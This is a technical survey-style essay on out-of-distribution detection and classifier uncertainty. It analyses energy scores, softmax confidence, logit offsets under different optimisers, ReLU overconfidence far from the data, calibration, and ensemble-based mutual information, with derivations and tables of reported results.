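Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, dropped the second training term. They compute log-sum-exp, which they call the **energy score**, from the logits of a classifier trained in the usual way and treat inputs with low values as OOD. They describe the score as "provably aligned with the density of inputs", unlike softmax confidence.

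Their case for it has two parts. One is the formula for p(x) above, which is a definition and holds for any logits with a finite Z. The other is that cross-entropy training lowers the energy of the training inputs, since it raises the correct logit. It also lowers the other logits, however, and the net effect depends on the probabilities. If a small step changes the logits directly along the negative gradient, log-sum-exp changes in proportion to

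$$p_y-\sum_j p_j^2.$$

Suppose 60% of the animals at some weight are dogs and the classifier gives a 60% probability of dog at that weight. Each dog of that weight in the training data raises the score by 0.08 units and each cat lowers it by 0.12, so the changes cancel on average. Once the posterior is right, further examples don't change the score on average, whether the weight is common or rare.

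With clean labels, the softmax probability of the correct class never quite reaches 1, so the energy score at training images can keep rising. The softmax confidence at those images rises too, so the rise in the score is not evidence that it contains information beyond the posterior.

The energy score does improve detection. Liu and colleagues trained a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 and tested it against six other image collections. The average FPR95 fell from 51.04% with softmax confidence to 33.01% with the energy score, and it fell on all six. The average AUROC rose only from 90.90% to 91.88%, and softmax confidence had the higher AUROC on textures and SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

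The energy score does not seem to work by approximating log density, because the log density from JEM, a model trained to get the density right, does worse. Against SVHN, Liu and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.91 for the ordinary classifier's energy score, 0.67 for JEM's log p(x) and 0.89 for JEM's softmax confidence.

A version of the energy score with extra training does set the offset. It adds a penalty when a training image has an energy above one margin or an image from a large collection of outliers has an energy below another. With this training, average FPR95 falls to 3.32% on CIFAR-10 and to 47.55% on CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes. The penalty vanishes once every image is on the correct side of its margin, so it trains the network to separate the two collections without requiring higher scores at denser inputs within either one.

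### Two sets of logits for one posterior

Morteza and Li showed that the energy score of a perfect classifier can rank inputs in the wrong order. Li was also an author of the energy-score paper. The mixture with means of −1 and 1, variance 1 and equal priors is enough to see it. With the squared-distance logits from the previous section, log-sum-exp is the log density plus a constant. Dropping the terms that both classes share leaves the linear logits x and −x, which have the same cross-entropy loss on any data. Their log-sum-exp comes out as follows:

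| x | Posterior for the positive class | Energy score, linear logits | True log density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5000 | 0.69 | −1.42 |
| 1 | 0.8808 | 1.13 | −1.49 |
| 4 | 0.9997 | 4.00 | −6.11 |

The score is highest where the density is lowest. The linear logits lack the offset −x²/2 − 2.11, and adding it to the third column gives the fourth. The sum of the exponentials of the linear logits has an infinite integral over all x, so it cannot be normalized to a density. The mixture with σ² = 4 from the previous section has the same posterior, and for that mixture the same scores happen to rank these three inputs correctly by density.

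This example proves that a correct posterior does not guarantee a useful energy score. Logistic regression would produce exactly these linear logits, but a deep network might learn something better. As an alternative, Morteza and Li fit one Gaussian per class, all with a shared covariance, to the network's last internal features and take the log-sum-exp of the resulting quadratic logits. They compare this Gaussian score with the others on the same Wide-ResNets and the same six OOD collections:

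| Score | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 51.04 | 90.90 | 80.41 | 75.53 |
| Energy score | 33.01 | 91.88 | 73.60 | 79.56 |
| Gaussian score | 37.21 | 93.23 | 57.03 | 82.67 |

The Gaussian score is clearly better than the energy score on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 it also has the higher AUROC, but the energy score accepts fewer OOD inputs at the usual threshold. The Gaussian score is optimal in theory only if the features are Gaussian in each class, and then only as a measure of density in feature space. The energy score has no such guarantee, yet it beats softmax confidence on every number in the table, so it must contain information that the largest softmax probability does not.

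### What ordinary training does to the offset

Take the log of each softmax probability, log p(k|x) = z_k − log-sum-exp, and average over the K classes. Rearranged, this gives

$$\log\sum_j e^{z_j}=\bar z(x)\;-\;\frac1K\sum_{k}\log p(k\mid x),$$

where $\bar z(x)$ is the mean logit. The energy score is thus the sum of two parts. The second can be computed from the softmax output alone. Any information beyond the class posterior has to come from the mean logit, which is where a common offset goes.

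In most networks the last layer is linear, so the logit of class k is $w_k\cdot h+b_k$, where h is the vector of features that the earlier layers compute from x. The mean logit is then $\bar w\cdot h+\bar b$, with $\bar w$ the average of the weight vectors and $\bar b$ the average bias. For one training example, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to $w_k$ is

$$\big(p(k\mid x)-t_k\big)\,h,$$

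where $t_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The probabilities sum to 1 and so do the targets, so these gradients sum to zero over the classes. Gradient descent moves the individual weight vectors but leaves their average where it started.

*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) gives this derivation for language models and extends it to gradient descent with momentum. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) reaches the same conclusion from a symmetry. Shifting all the weights attached to one feature by the same amount does not change the softmax output, so gradient descent with very small steps conserves the sum of those weights. According to *Transformative or Conservative* (2025), these sums, one per feature, are the only independent quantities that a classification layer conserves.

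The earlier layers do not adapt to the average weight vector either. The gradient that reaches them is the sum of $(p(k\mid x)-t_k)\,w_k$, which does not change when the same vector is added to every $w_k$. So in this setting the mean logit is a random projection of the features, and the projection is fixed at initialisation. The mean logit could still differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, for instance if one group has larger features, but the loss does not favour such a difference.

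Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, gradually removes even the initial average of the weight vectors. Subtracting the average $\bar w$ from every weight vector doesn't change the predictions but reduces the sum of the squared lengths, so a solution that minimises the loss plus a penalty on that sum must have $\bar w=0$. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 10⁻⁴, which Kunin and colleagues used in one of their runs, plain gradient descent would still have 37% of the initial average left after 100,000 steps. They checked their formulas for these training dynamics on VGG-16, an image classifier.

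If the mean logit is zero, the energy score is a function of the softmax output. With two classes it equals −½ log[p(1 − p)], where p is the probability of either class. It rises with the larger probability, so it ranks all inputs in the same order as softmax confidence and has the same AUROC and FPR95. The linear logits x and −x have a mean of zero, which is why their energy score in the table above rose only with confidence.

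With more classes, the largest probability and the energy score can rank inputs differently, because the energy score then gives equal weight to the log of every probability, however small. For example, two outputs over ten classes can both have a largest probability of 0.99 but different energy scores. If one spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over the other nine classes, its score is 6.12. If the other puts almost all of it on a single class and 10⁻⁸ on each of the remaining eight, its score is 15.2. Someone with the full softmax output, to enough decimal places, could compute both scores without the logits.

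This may explain some examples in the literature. Liu and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN image with softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. A network with zero-mean logits would give a score of 11.19 if it assigned a probability of 0.000004 to each of nine classes and the rest to the tenth, and that confidence also rounds to 1.0. It could also give a score of 7.11 with a confidence of 0.99. The example is therefore compatible with a score that contains no information beyond the posterior.

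Another of their results gives an indirect measurement of the mean logit. They tried dividing the logits by a temperature T before taking log-sum-exp and multiplying the result by T. For large T,

$$T\log\sum_k e^{z_k/T}\approx T\log K+\bar z+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(z)}{2T},$$

where Var(z) is the variance of the logits across classes. The first term is the same for every input and the last becomes small, so the mean logit comes to dominate unless it hardly varies at all. As they raised T towards 1,000, in-distribution and OOD inputs became harder to tell apart. That is what one would expect if the mean logit carries little information about familiarity, though it does not establish how little.

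### Other optimisers and penalties

The derivation assumes a linear last layer, cross-entropy and gradient descent with or without momentum. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, does not meet the last condition. It divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of that weight's past gradients, so the steps for different classes no longer cancel. In a language model the classes are tokens (words or pieces of words), and the vectors of rare tokens get proportionally larger steps.

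Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured the effect in models with 125 to 760 million parameters. With Adam, the average output vector ended up 0.63 to 0.82 times as long as a typical output vector. When they changed Adam to use the same divisor for all tokens, this ratio dropped to between 0.01 and 0.03. The paired models still predicted text about equally well, with test losses around 3 that differed by at most 0.06. Since changing the optimiser nearly removed the offset with little effect on prediction, the offset seems unlikely to measure how much similar text a model has trained on.

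Developers may want to control the offset because large logits cause rounding errors. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, cite a case where rounding a logit of 128.5 to 128 changes a probability from 0.142 to 0.091. They subtract the average output vector from every output vector after each training step, which sets the mean logit to exactly zero for every input without changing the probabilities, the loss or the gradients. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) describes this centering as a way to suppress the same instability. The energy score of a model trained this way is exactly a function of its softmax output.

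A more common remedy is z-loss, which dates from Google's PaLM model and is also used in several later models, including OLMo and Chameleon. It adds a small multiple of the squared log-sum-exp to the loss. Unlike cross-entropy, this term depends on the offset, but it pulls the energy score towards zero at every training input, common or rare. Google's Gemma 2 instead squeezes its logits into the range from −30 to 30. Raw logits from two language models may therefore differ for reasons largely unrelated to how familiar the text is.

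### Uncertainty scores built on raw logits

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 correctly observe that softmax discards the overall size of the logits, and infer that this size measures the model's knowledge. Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, apply this idea to conformal prediction, which outputs a set of classes guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability. They scale the underlying scores by a function of the energy score, so that easy inputs get smaller sets and hard ones get larger ones. On CIFAR-100, this shrinks the average set from one standard method from 16.4 classes to 11.3 at 97.5% coverage, but leaves it at 3.13 at 90% coverage.

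They justify the choice with a proposition that the energy is a valid measure of epistemic uncertainty because it is linear in the negative log of "the model-implied data density". But they define that density as the exponentiated energy score divided by its integral, so the proposition would hold for a network with any offset. The smaller sets are a real gain, and the coverage guarantee does not depend on the proposition, but neither shows that the score tracks the density of the data.

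A language model may give its first choice a low probability because it has no good answer or because it has several. In *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the example of a model asked to name an American president, which may give its first choice a probability of only 0.377 because many answers are right. They try to separate the two cases by treating the K largest logits as amounts of evidence. They define epistemic uncertainty as K divided by the sum of those logits after adding 1 to each.

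They acknowledge that logits of 20 and 18 give the same probabilities as 30 and 28, but argue that cross-entropy still penalises the shift during training. They split the loss into a term from evidential learning, a method that constrains the size of the logits, and the remaining terms. The algebra is right, but it does not support their conclusion. If the first class is correct, the shift raises the evidential term from 0.644 to 0.660 and lowers the remaining terms from −0.517 to −0.533. The loss is 0.127 in both cases, and its gradients with respect to the logits are identical. Yet their measure of epistemic uncertainty falls from 0.050 to 0.033.

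Under cross-entropy, once a model gives each of three answers to a question a probability of one third, further examples in the same proportions don't change its logits on average. A model that has met the question 3,000 times, with the three answers equally often, therefore won't necessarily have larger logits than one that has met it three times.

The score still separates correct from incorrect answers better than probability or entropy in all six models tested on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, its AUROC is 71.8%, compared with 64.3% for entropy. The logits therefore contain something useful that the two simpler scores miss, but the gain could come either from the common offset, which softmax removes, or from the way the score uses the probabilities. Subtracting the mean logit over the whole vocabulary and recomputing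 the score would distinguish these explanations, because centred logits can be computed from the softmax output alone.

Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, address another weakness of scores based on probabilities. Semantic entropy is computed by sampling several answers to a question, grouping them by meaning and taking the entropy over the groups. If all the answers agree, the entropy is zero even when they are wrong, and in some datasets nearly half of unanimous answers are wrong. Semantic energy instead uses the average raw logit of the sampled tokens. On questions with unanimous answers, its AUROC is between 58.9% and 66.7%, compared with 50% for semantic entropy, which gives all these questions the same score.

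The logit of a sampled token equals its log probability plus the log-sum-exp at that position. For simplicity, the paper assumes that the log-sum-exp is constant across positions. If it were also constant across questions, the average logit would be the average log probability plus a constant, and the ranking of answers would come entirely from softmax probabilities. Semantic entropy discards those probabilities when there is only one group, so it is unsurprising that restoring them helps. Since semantic entropy is the only baseline, the experiments do not show whether the log-sum-exp adds anything.

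They concede part of this in their conclusion. Cross-entropy leaves the "scale" of the logits free, they write, so logits behave like energies only because of initialisation and regularisation. (Strictly, only a common offset is free. Multiplying the logits by a constant does change the loss.)

A language model assigns a probability to the whole text it has read by multiplying its softmax probabilities for each token given the preceding tokens. This product does not depend on the logits' common offset at any position, because it is computed only from softmax probabilities.

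*Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) applies the logit approach to models that reveal only their text. It trains a second, open model to reproduce the first model's responses and reads evidence from the second model's logits, on the grounds that softmax "eliminates absolute evidence scale". But the first model's responses depend on its logits only through the probabilities, so they contain no information about the logits' common offset. The second model's offset comes from its own initialisation and training.

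## What softmax confidence measures: ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar inputs

Someone using a classifier may want to know which class an input belongs to, or whether the input is like the training data. People often use softmax confidence, meaning the largest class probability or the entropy of the class distribution, to answer both questions.

An example with two features keeps these questions apart. The feature x₁ follows the mixture from the previous sections, with two equally common classes at means of −1 and 1 and a variance of 1. The feature x₂ is a standard normal that has nothing to do with the class or with x₁, like the temperature of the clinic's waiting room. Four inputs cover the possible combinations:

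| Input (x₁, x₂) | Largest class probability | Input density | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.097 | ambiguous, familiar |
| (0, 6) | 0.5 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | ambiguous, unfamiliar |
| (1.5, 0) | 0.953 | 0.074 | clear, familiar |
| (1.5, 6) | 0.953 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | clear, unfamiliar |

Confidence depends only on x₁. A confidence threshold of 0.9 rejects (0, 0), where the density is highest, and accepts (1.5, 6), where the density is about 86 million times lower. This is the right choice for avoiding mistakes, because the more probable class is correct 95.3% of the time at (1.5, 6) and only half the time at (0, 0).

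How well confidence detects OOD inputs here depends entirely on where they lie, even though the classifier stays the same and its posterior is exact. If the OOD inputs differ from the training data only in that x₂ averages 6 instead of 0, confidence has an AUROC of exactly 50%, while the input density separates the two groups almost perfectly. If the OOD inputs all have x₁ = 0, the AUROC of confidence is 100%, and if they all have x₁ = 4, it is about 0.1%.

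### The largest class probability as an OOD score

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed a detector now called maximum softmax probability. It flags an input if the largest class probability falls below a threshold. It needs no extra training and no examples of out-of-distribution inputs.

Softmax confidence detected misclassified inputs from the ordinary test set with an AUROC of 97% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100. It also detected images from other datasets, separating CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%, and MNIST digits from letters in various typefaces with an AUROC of 85%.

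Softmax confidence detects unfamiliar inputs by ranking them below familiar ones, and its raw value can mislead. An MNIST classifier given random Gaussian noise assigned its chosen digit a probability of 91% on average, which alone would give no reason to suspect noise. The AUROC for separating noise from real digits was still 90%, because most real digits got even higher probabilities.

Confidence was worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs when they were only slightly harder to classify than familiar ones. One of their speech recognisers had an error rate of 29.69% on clean audio and 30.43% with background noise mixed in. With restaurant noise, its confidence separated noisy from clean speech with an AUROC of only 68%. A module they added and trained to detect artificial noise reached 95% on the same test. Like x₂ in the example, background noise makes the input unusual but has little effect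 on which class is most likely.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared many scores on classifiers for four image datasets. Simple scores based on class probabilities were the best at catching misclassifications for both network types tested. But no kind of score was consistently best at detecting OOD inputs. The best score depended on how the trained network arranged its features and on how different the new images were from the training images.

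### Confidence far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that scaling up almost any input to a ReLU network eventually pushes the network's confidence towards 1. ReLU units pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.

The proof starts from the pattern of which units are active. While this pattern is fixed, every layer is a linear map plus a constant, so the logits are linear functions of the input plus constants. A network has finitely many units, so finitely many patterns divide the input space into finitely many regions. Each region is convex, meaning the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it.

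Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it along a ray away from the origin. The ray cannot leave a convex region and come back later. Since there are only finitely many regions to pass through, it must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the logits are

$$z_k(\alpha x)=\alpha\,v_k\cdot x+a_k,$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are constants for that region. If class k has the largest $v_k\cdot x$, its probability is

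$$p(k\mid \alpha x)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq k}\exp\!\big(-\alpha\,(v_k-v_j)\cdot x+a_j-a_k\big)}.$$

As α grows, every exponential goes to zero and the probability goes to 1. With two classes and no constant terms in the logits, a logit lead of 2 gives a probability of 88%. Multiplying the input by ten raises the lead to 20 and the probability to 99.9999998%.

The argument fails if two classes tie for the largest $v_k\cdot x$. Hein and colleagues assume that no two classes have the same $v$ in any region, so ties occur only in a negligible share of directions. Dividing the logits by a temperature, a common way to soften confidence, slows the rise in confidence but doesn't change its limit.

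The theorem implies that high confidence is no evidence that an input is close to the training data. It does not by itself imply that the network is wrong. In the four-case example, the log odds are exactly 2x₁, so the true posterior also approaches certainty along every ray from the origin except the two along the x₂ axis.

Other architectures extrapolate differently. Hein and colleagues also analyse radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training inputs. Far from all the training inputs, every logit is close to zero, so each of the K classes gets a probability near 1/K.

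Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not strictly apply to images. To test whether the bounds prevent high confidence, Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for an MNIST classifier and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 one. They then clipped the pixels to the permitted range. For each of the four ordinary classifiers they tested, confidence was still above 95% on at least 98.7% of the images.

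They also searched near noise images for ones with higher confidence, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale. The CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence on the resulting noise rounded to 100%. The AUROC was 3.5%, so the classifier was nearly always more confident on a noise image than on a real photograph.

Training can remove this behaviour. Hein and colleagues added such noise images to the training set and penalised confidence on them. The AUROC rose from 3.5% to 99.9% on the noise and from 85.0% to 98.1% on SVHN, while the test error on CIFAR-10 hardly changed, going from 8.87% to 8.44%. Two classifiers can be about equally good at CIFAR-10 and behave in opposite ways on noise, because the CIFAR-10 labels do not determine what the output there should be. The extra training did not help the classifier detect CIFAR-100 images, which look much like CIFAR-10's, and the AUROC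 on them was 85.6% before and 85.2% after.

### Why confidence often falls on unfamiliar images

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) point out in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* that softmax confidence usually has an AUROC between 75% and 99% on OOD benchmarks. The AUROC should be around 50% if confidence were unrelated to familiarity in practice. They argue that scaled-up inputs are a poor guide to unfamiliar photographs, whose pixels stay in the normal range, and they attribute the benchmark results to two tendencies of trained networks.

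Training tends to give the classes last-layer weight vectors of similar length, spread evenly in different directions, with the features of each class clustered along its own vector. This leaves a large region between the clusters where no class has a high probability. To test whether the arrangement matters, Pearce and colleagues trained small networks on three of the MNIST digits, with the last-layer weights either frozen in various positions or free to train. All the networks reached about 99.5% accuracy, but the AUROC against Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, was high only when the weights were evenly spread or free to train.

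The other tendency concerns the features. The later layers of a deep network respond to patterns that distinguish the training classes. An unfamiliar image usually contains fewer of these patterns, or contains them in odd combinations. Its feature vector h is therefore often shorter and less well aligned with any one class. For evenly spread weight vectors of length 1, Pearce and colleagues approximate the largest class probability as

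$$\frac{1}{1+(K-1)\exp\!\big[-\|h\|\,\big(\tfrac{1}{K-1}+\cos\theta\big)\big]},$$

where θ is the angle between h and the nearest class's weight vector. With ten classes, a feature vector of length 10 in perfect alignment gives a confidence of 99.99%. Halving the length lowers this to 96.6%, and lowering the cosine to 0.5 as well brings it down to 70.2%.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a similar pattern across eight image and text datasets. As inputs became less like the training data, the outputs drifted towards the best prediction that ignores the input, which for a classifier is the share of each class in the training set. They attribute this to the features shrinking, so that the network's constant terms largely determine the output. They also found exceptions, such as inputs deliberately altered to mislead the network,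 and do not claim to know exactly when the drift occurs. The drift would end at 10% for each of ten equally common classes, but at 90% cat for a classifier trained on data from a clinic where nine in ten patients are cats, which could easily be mistaken for a confident prediction.

Pearce and colleagues studied how often softmax confidence fails and why. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on each of five datasets and used the other four as OOD inputs. The mean AUROC was 87.7% for the largest probability, 88.4% for entropy, and 92.6% for a feature density, which they obtained by fitting a Gaussian mixture to the output of the last hidden layer.

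Entropy falls 11.6 points short of 100%, and Pearce and colleagues split this gap into two parts. The feature density recovers 4.2 points, which come from OOD inputs that lie beyond the training clusters, where confidence is even higher, and from training inputs whose confidence is low because their classes overlap. They attribute the other 7.4 points to OOD inputs that have the same features as training inputs.

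| Trained on | AUROC of entropy | Points lost to extrapolation and class overlap | Points lost to shared features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.7 | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 90.9 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 88.4 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

On Fashion-MNIST, most of the loss comes from extrapolation and class overlap, while on CIFAR-100 nearly all of it comes from shared features. The estimates for shared features may be too high because they also include the effect of any flaw in the fitted mixture.

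Pearce and colleagues repeated the test with a network pre-trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The mean AUROC rose to 99.0% for the largest probability, 99.5% for entropy and 100.0% for feature density. However, they also used different datasets, including satellite images, pets and flowers. These may be easier to tell apart, so pre-training may not account for the whole improvement.

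This is consistent with the proof that any input density is compatible with any class posterior. The softmax output of a network trained on MNIST is as compatible with an input density concentrated on clothing as with one concentrated on digits. Hein and colleagues' MNIST classifier had an average confidence of 99.1% on digits and 65.4% on clothing, so under the clothing density the common images would get lower confidence on average.

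The correlation between confidence and familiarity is therefore an empirical fact about how networks trained on some datasets respond to inputs from others. It depends on details that have little effect on accuracy, such as the positions of the last-layer weights.

### Where ambiguity and unfamiliarity come apart

Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks contain few ambiguous images and that their OOD images come from unrelated datasets. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested harder cases in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*.

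Many ImageNet photographs have more than one valid label. A picture of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, each of which is an ImageNet class. A classifier should spread its probability over all three, although the picture is an ordinary member of the dataset. Li and colleagues took the images for which human annotators had given several labels and compared them with ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of things outside the 1,000 classes. The AUROC of scores based on the logits was only about 60%. (Mukhoti and colleagues study the same problem with Dirty-MNIST, which adds deliberately ambiguous digits to MNIST.)

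Softmax confidence can also be high for unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then gave it pictures of dogs. It classified the dogs as trucks, with confidence so similar to that for real trucks that no threshold could separate them. The network had only needed features that distinguish trucks from cars, and on those features the dogs resembled trucks. *CORE* (2026) finds that logit-based scores are the most consistent across architectures in its benchmarks, but that they all miss out-of-distribution inputs with confident logits.

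Such errors are common in ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Li and colleagues tested 14 models on three datasets: ImageNet-OOD, a set of textures, and a set of plant and animal photographs. The FPR95 averaged 66.5% for the largest probability and above 60% for entropy, the largest logit and the energy score. The largest model, pre-trained on internet-scale data, did better than most, but with the largest probability as the score it still accepted 56% of ImageNet-OOD and 48% of the textures.

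They also tested BART, a language model that decides whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Its accuracy on the data it was trained for is 96.3%. When the OOD pairs came from image captions, the FPR95 was between 95.0% and 95.7%, depending on the score. Random guessing gives 95%, so none of the scores did better than guessing. For pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia text, the FPR95 was between 82.6% and 88.4%.

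The caption dataset uses the same three labels, so the model may well classify most of its pairs correctly. If it does, its high confidence is appropriate, as it is at (1.5, 6) in the four-case example. It would still be a mistake to treat that confidence as a sign that the captions came from the training distribution.

Li and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a classifier trained only on in-distribution classes to identify OOD inputs. Their experiments support this as a warning against relying on confidence in general, but they do not contradict the high AUROCs that Pearce and colleagues report for digits against clothing. Those AUROCs are weak evidence of how the same score will perform on ImageNet.

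A narrow training set can make even very unusual inputs hard to detect. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on eight datasets, each containing only one kind of image, such as tissue slides or satellite photographs. Image style is the same in every class, so it does not help classification, and training does little to make the network keep features that represent it. In six of the eight cases, the features effectively varied in only about as many directions as there were classes. The FPR95 could exceed 50% even when the OOD images were of a completely different kind.

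Yang and colleagues also prove a bound that explains this. Suppose that OOD inputs have features like those of the training data in the directions that separate the classes, and that the last layer nearly ignores all other directions. Then the largest probability and the energy score each have almost the same distribution for the two groups. Image style is then another example of x₂. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that the small weights a network learns discard information that could separate known from unknown classes.

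### What calibration promises

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of all the inputs to which it gives an 80% probability of dog, 80% should be dogs. Calibration alone is a weak requirement, because a classifier that always outputs a 50% probability of dog is calibrated in a clinic where half the patients are dogs.

*Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) defines perfect calibration more strictly. The probability at each input must equal the long-run share of the class at that input, so the classifier must output the exact posterior. In the four-case example, a classifier that lowered its confidence at (1.5, 6) because the input was unusual would no longer be perfectly calibrated. Calibration on cats and dogs also doesn't guarantee anything about an aeroplane, for which neither label is correct.

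In practice, people measure calibration on a test set, where rare inputs barely affect the result. In the example, x₂ exceeds 6 about once in a billion draws, so a test set of 10,000 inputs would almost certainly contain no such input. A classifier could give the wrong class a probability of 100% whenever x₂ exceeds 6, and its average calibration would barely change. Grefsrud and colleagues make the same point about calibration measures that average over a whole test set.

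People often recalibrate a classifier by applying an increasing function to its largest probability, so that the reported confidence matches the accuracy. This cannot improve OOD detection based on that probability, because the inputs keep the same ranking by confidence.

Grefsrud and colleagues compared six methods on artificial data with two features and a known posterior. Four used neural networks, including an ensemble of separately trained networks. The other two were Bayesian methods without a fixed number of parameters. All six were reasonably well calibrated where training data were plentiful. Far from the data, uncertainty increased for the other two methods, but not consistently for any of the four that used neural networks.

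But the more cautious methods were not always closer to the true posterior. In one of the two datasets, the true posterior of one class is about 95% at the start of the sparse outer region and keeps rising further out. The neural networks' confident predictions there matched it almost perfectly, while the Bayesian methods moved towards 50% and were less well calibrated. The networks had little data in that region, and their extrapolation happened to suit this dataset. In the other dataset, the networks' predictions in the outer region were first too low and then too high.

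Grefsrud and colleagues explain the conflict by estimating the probability that an animal of a given weight is a dog. If s of the N animals seen at that weight were dogs, the estimate s/N is correct on average, but it is 100% when the only animal seen is a dog. Adding one imaginary animal of each species changes the estimate to (s + 1)/(N + 2), which is 50% with no data and 67% after one dog. The new estimate is more sensible when there are few animals, but its bias towards 50% means it is not perfectly calibrated. With thousands of animals, the two estimates are nearly the same.

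## Uncertainty about the classifier's parameters

A softmax output of 50% doesn't show whether the classifier learned it from two animals or two thousand. One way to tell is to measure how much the prediction varies among classifiers that fit the training data about equally well. In a **deep ensemble**, several copies of a network start from different random weights and train separately on the same data. A **Bayesian neural network** has a probability distribution over its weights, and each draw from it gives another classifier. Both methods average the classifiers' class probabilities to get the final prediction. Many researchers use the disagreement between the classifiers to detect OOD inputs, expecting them to agree where they had training data and differ elsewhere.

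### Splitting the entropy of an average

Write w for a classifier's weights. The entropy of the averaged prediction has two parts:

$$\underbrace{H\big[\mathbb E_w\,p(y\mid x,w)\big]}_{\text{predictive entropy}}=\underbrace{\mathbb E_w\,H\big[p(y\mid x,w)\big]}_{\text{expected entropy}}+\underbrace{I(y;w\mid x)}_{\text{mutual information}}.$$

The expected entropy is the average uncertainty of the individual classifiers, and people use it to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. The **mutual information** is the average amount by which learning the right weights would reduce uncertainty about the label. People use it to estimate epistemic uncertainty, and it is zero when all the classifiers agree.

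Two ensembles of two models each can have the same average prediction for different reasons:

| Probability of dog in each model | Average | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 99% and 1% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

*JUCAL* compares the bottom row to doctors who give contradictory diagnoses. The averaged softmax output is identical in both rows, so telling them apart requires keeping the individual predictions.

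*Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) approximates the mutual information as half the sum, over the classes, of the variance of the class probability divided by its mean. For two models that give a class probabilities of 60% and 40%, the approximation is 0.0200 and the exact value is 0.0201. It is much less accurate for large disagreements, giving 0.48 for the bottom row of the table. With two classes, the approximation becomes ½r(1−r)v, where r is the class probability and v is the variance of the log odds across models. The mutual information is therefore small wherever one class is nearly certain, even if the models disagree about the exact log odds.

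### How the training inputs enter

Bayes' rule gives the distribution over weights after training on data D:

$$p(w\mid D)\;\propto\;p(w)\prod_i p(y_i\mid x_i,w).$$

The input density does not appear in the posterior over the weights, because a factor p(xᵢ) would be the same for all weights and would cancel. The locations of the training inputs still matter, since a label narrows down the weights only if different weights predict different labels for its input.

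Logistic regression with a single slope w and no intercept shows how this works. The class probability is r = 1/(1+exp(−wx)), and the second derivative of the log likelihood for one example is −x²r(1−r), whatever the label. The information about the slope from each example is therefore, on average,

$$J=\int x^2\,r(x)\,\big(1-r(x)\big)\,q(x)\,dx,$$

where q is the input density. With N examples and little prior knowledge, the variance of the slope is about 1/(NJ). An example at x = 0 contributes nothing, because the slope has no effect there. One at a very large x contributes almost nothing, because its label is nearly certain in advance.

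The three mixtures with the posterior 1/(1+exp(−2x)) give the following results for 1,000 training examples:

| Variance of each class | Density at x = 4 | J | Standard deviation of the slope | Standard deviation of the log odds at x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0998 | 0.022 | 0.21 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.0022 | 0.067 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| 0.25 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.041 | 0.16 | 0.62 |

The log odds at x = 4 are most uncertain in the mixture where x = 4 is most common. The density affects the uncertainty only through J, a single number that depends on where the data lie but barely constrains the density at any particular input. Once the slope is known, it applies to every input, including those that never occur in training.

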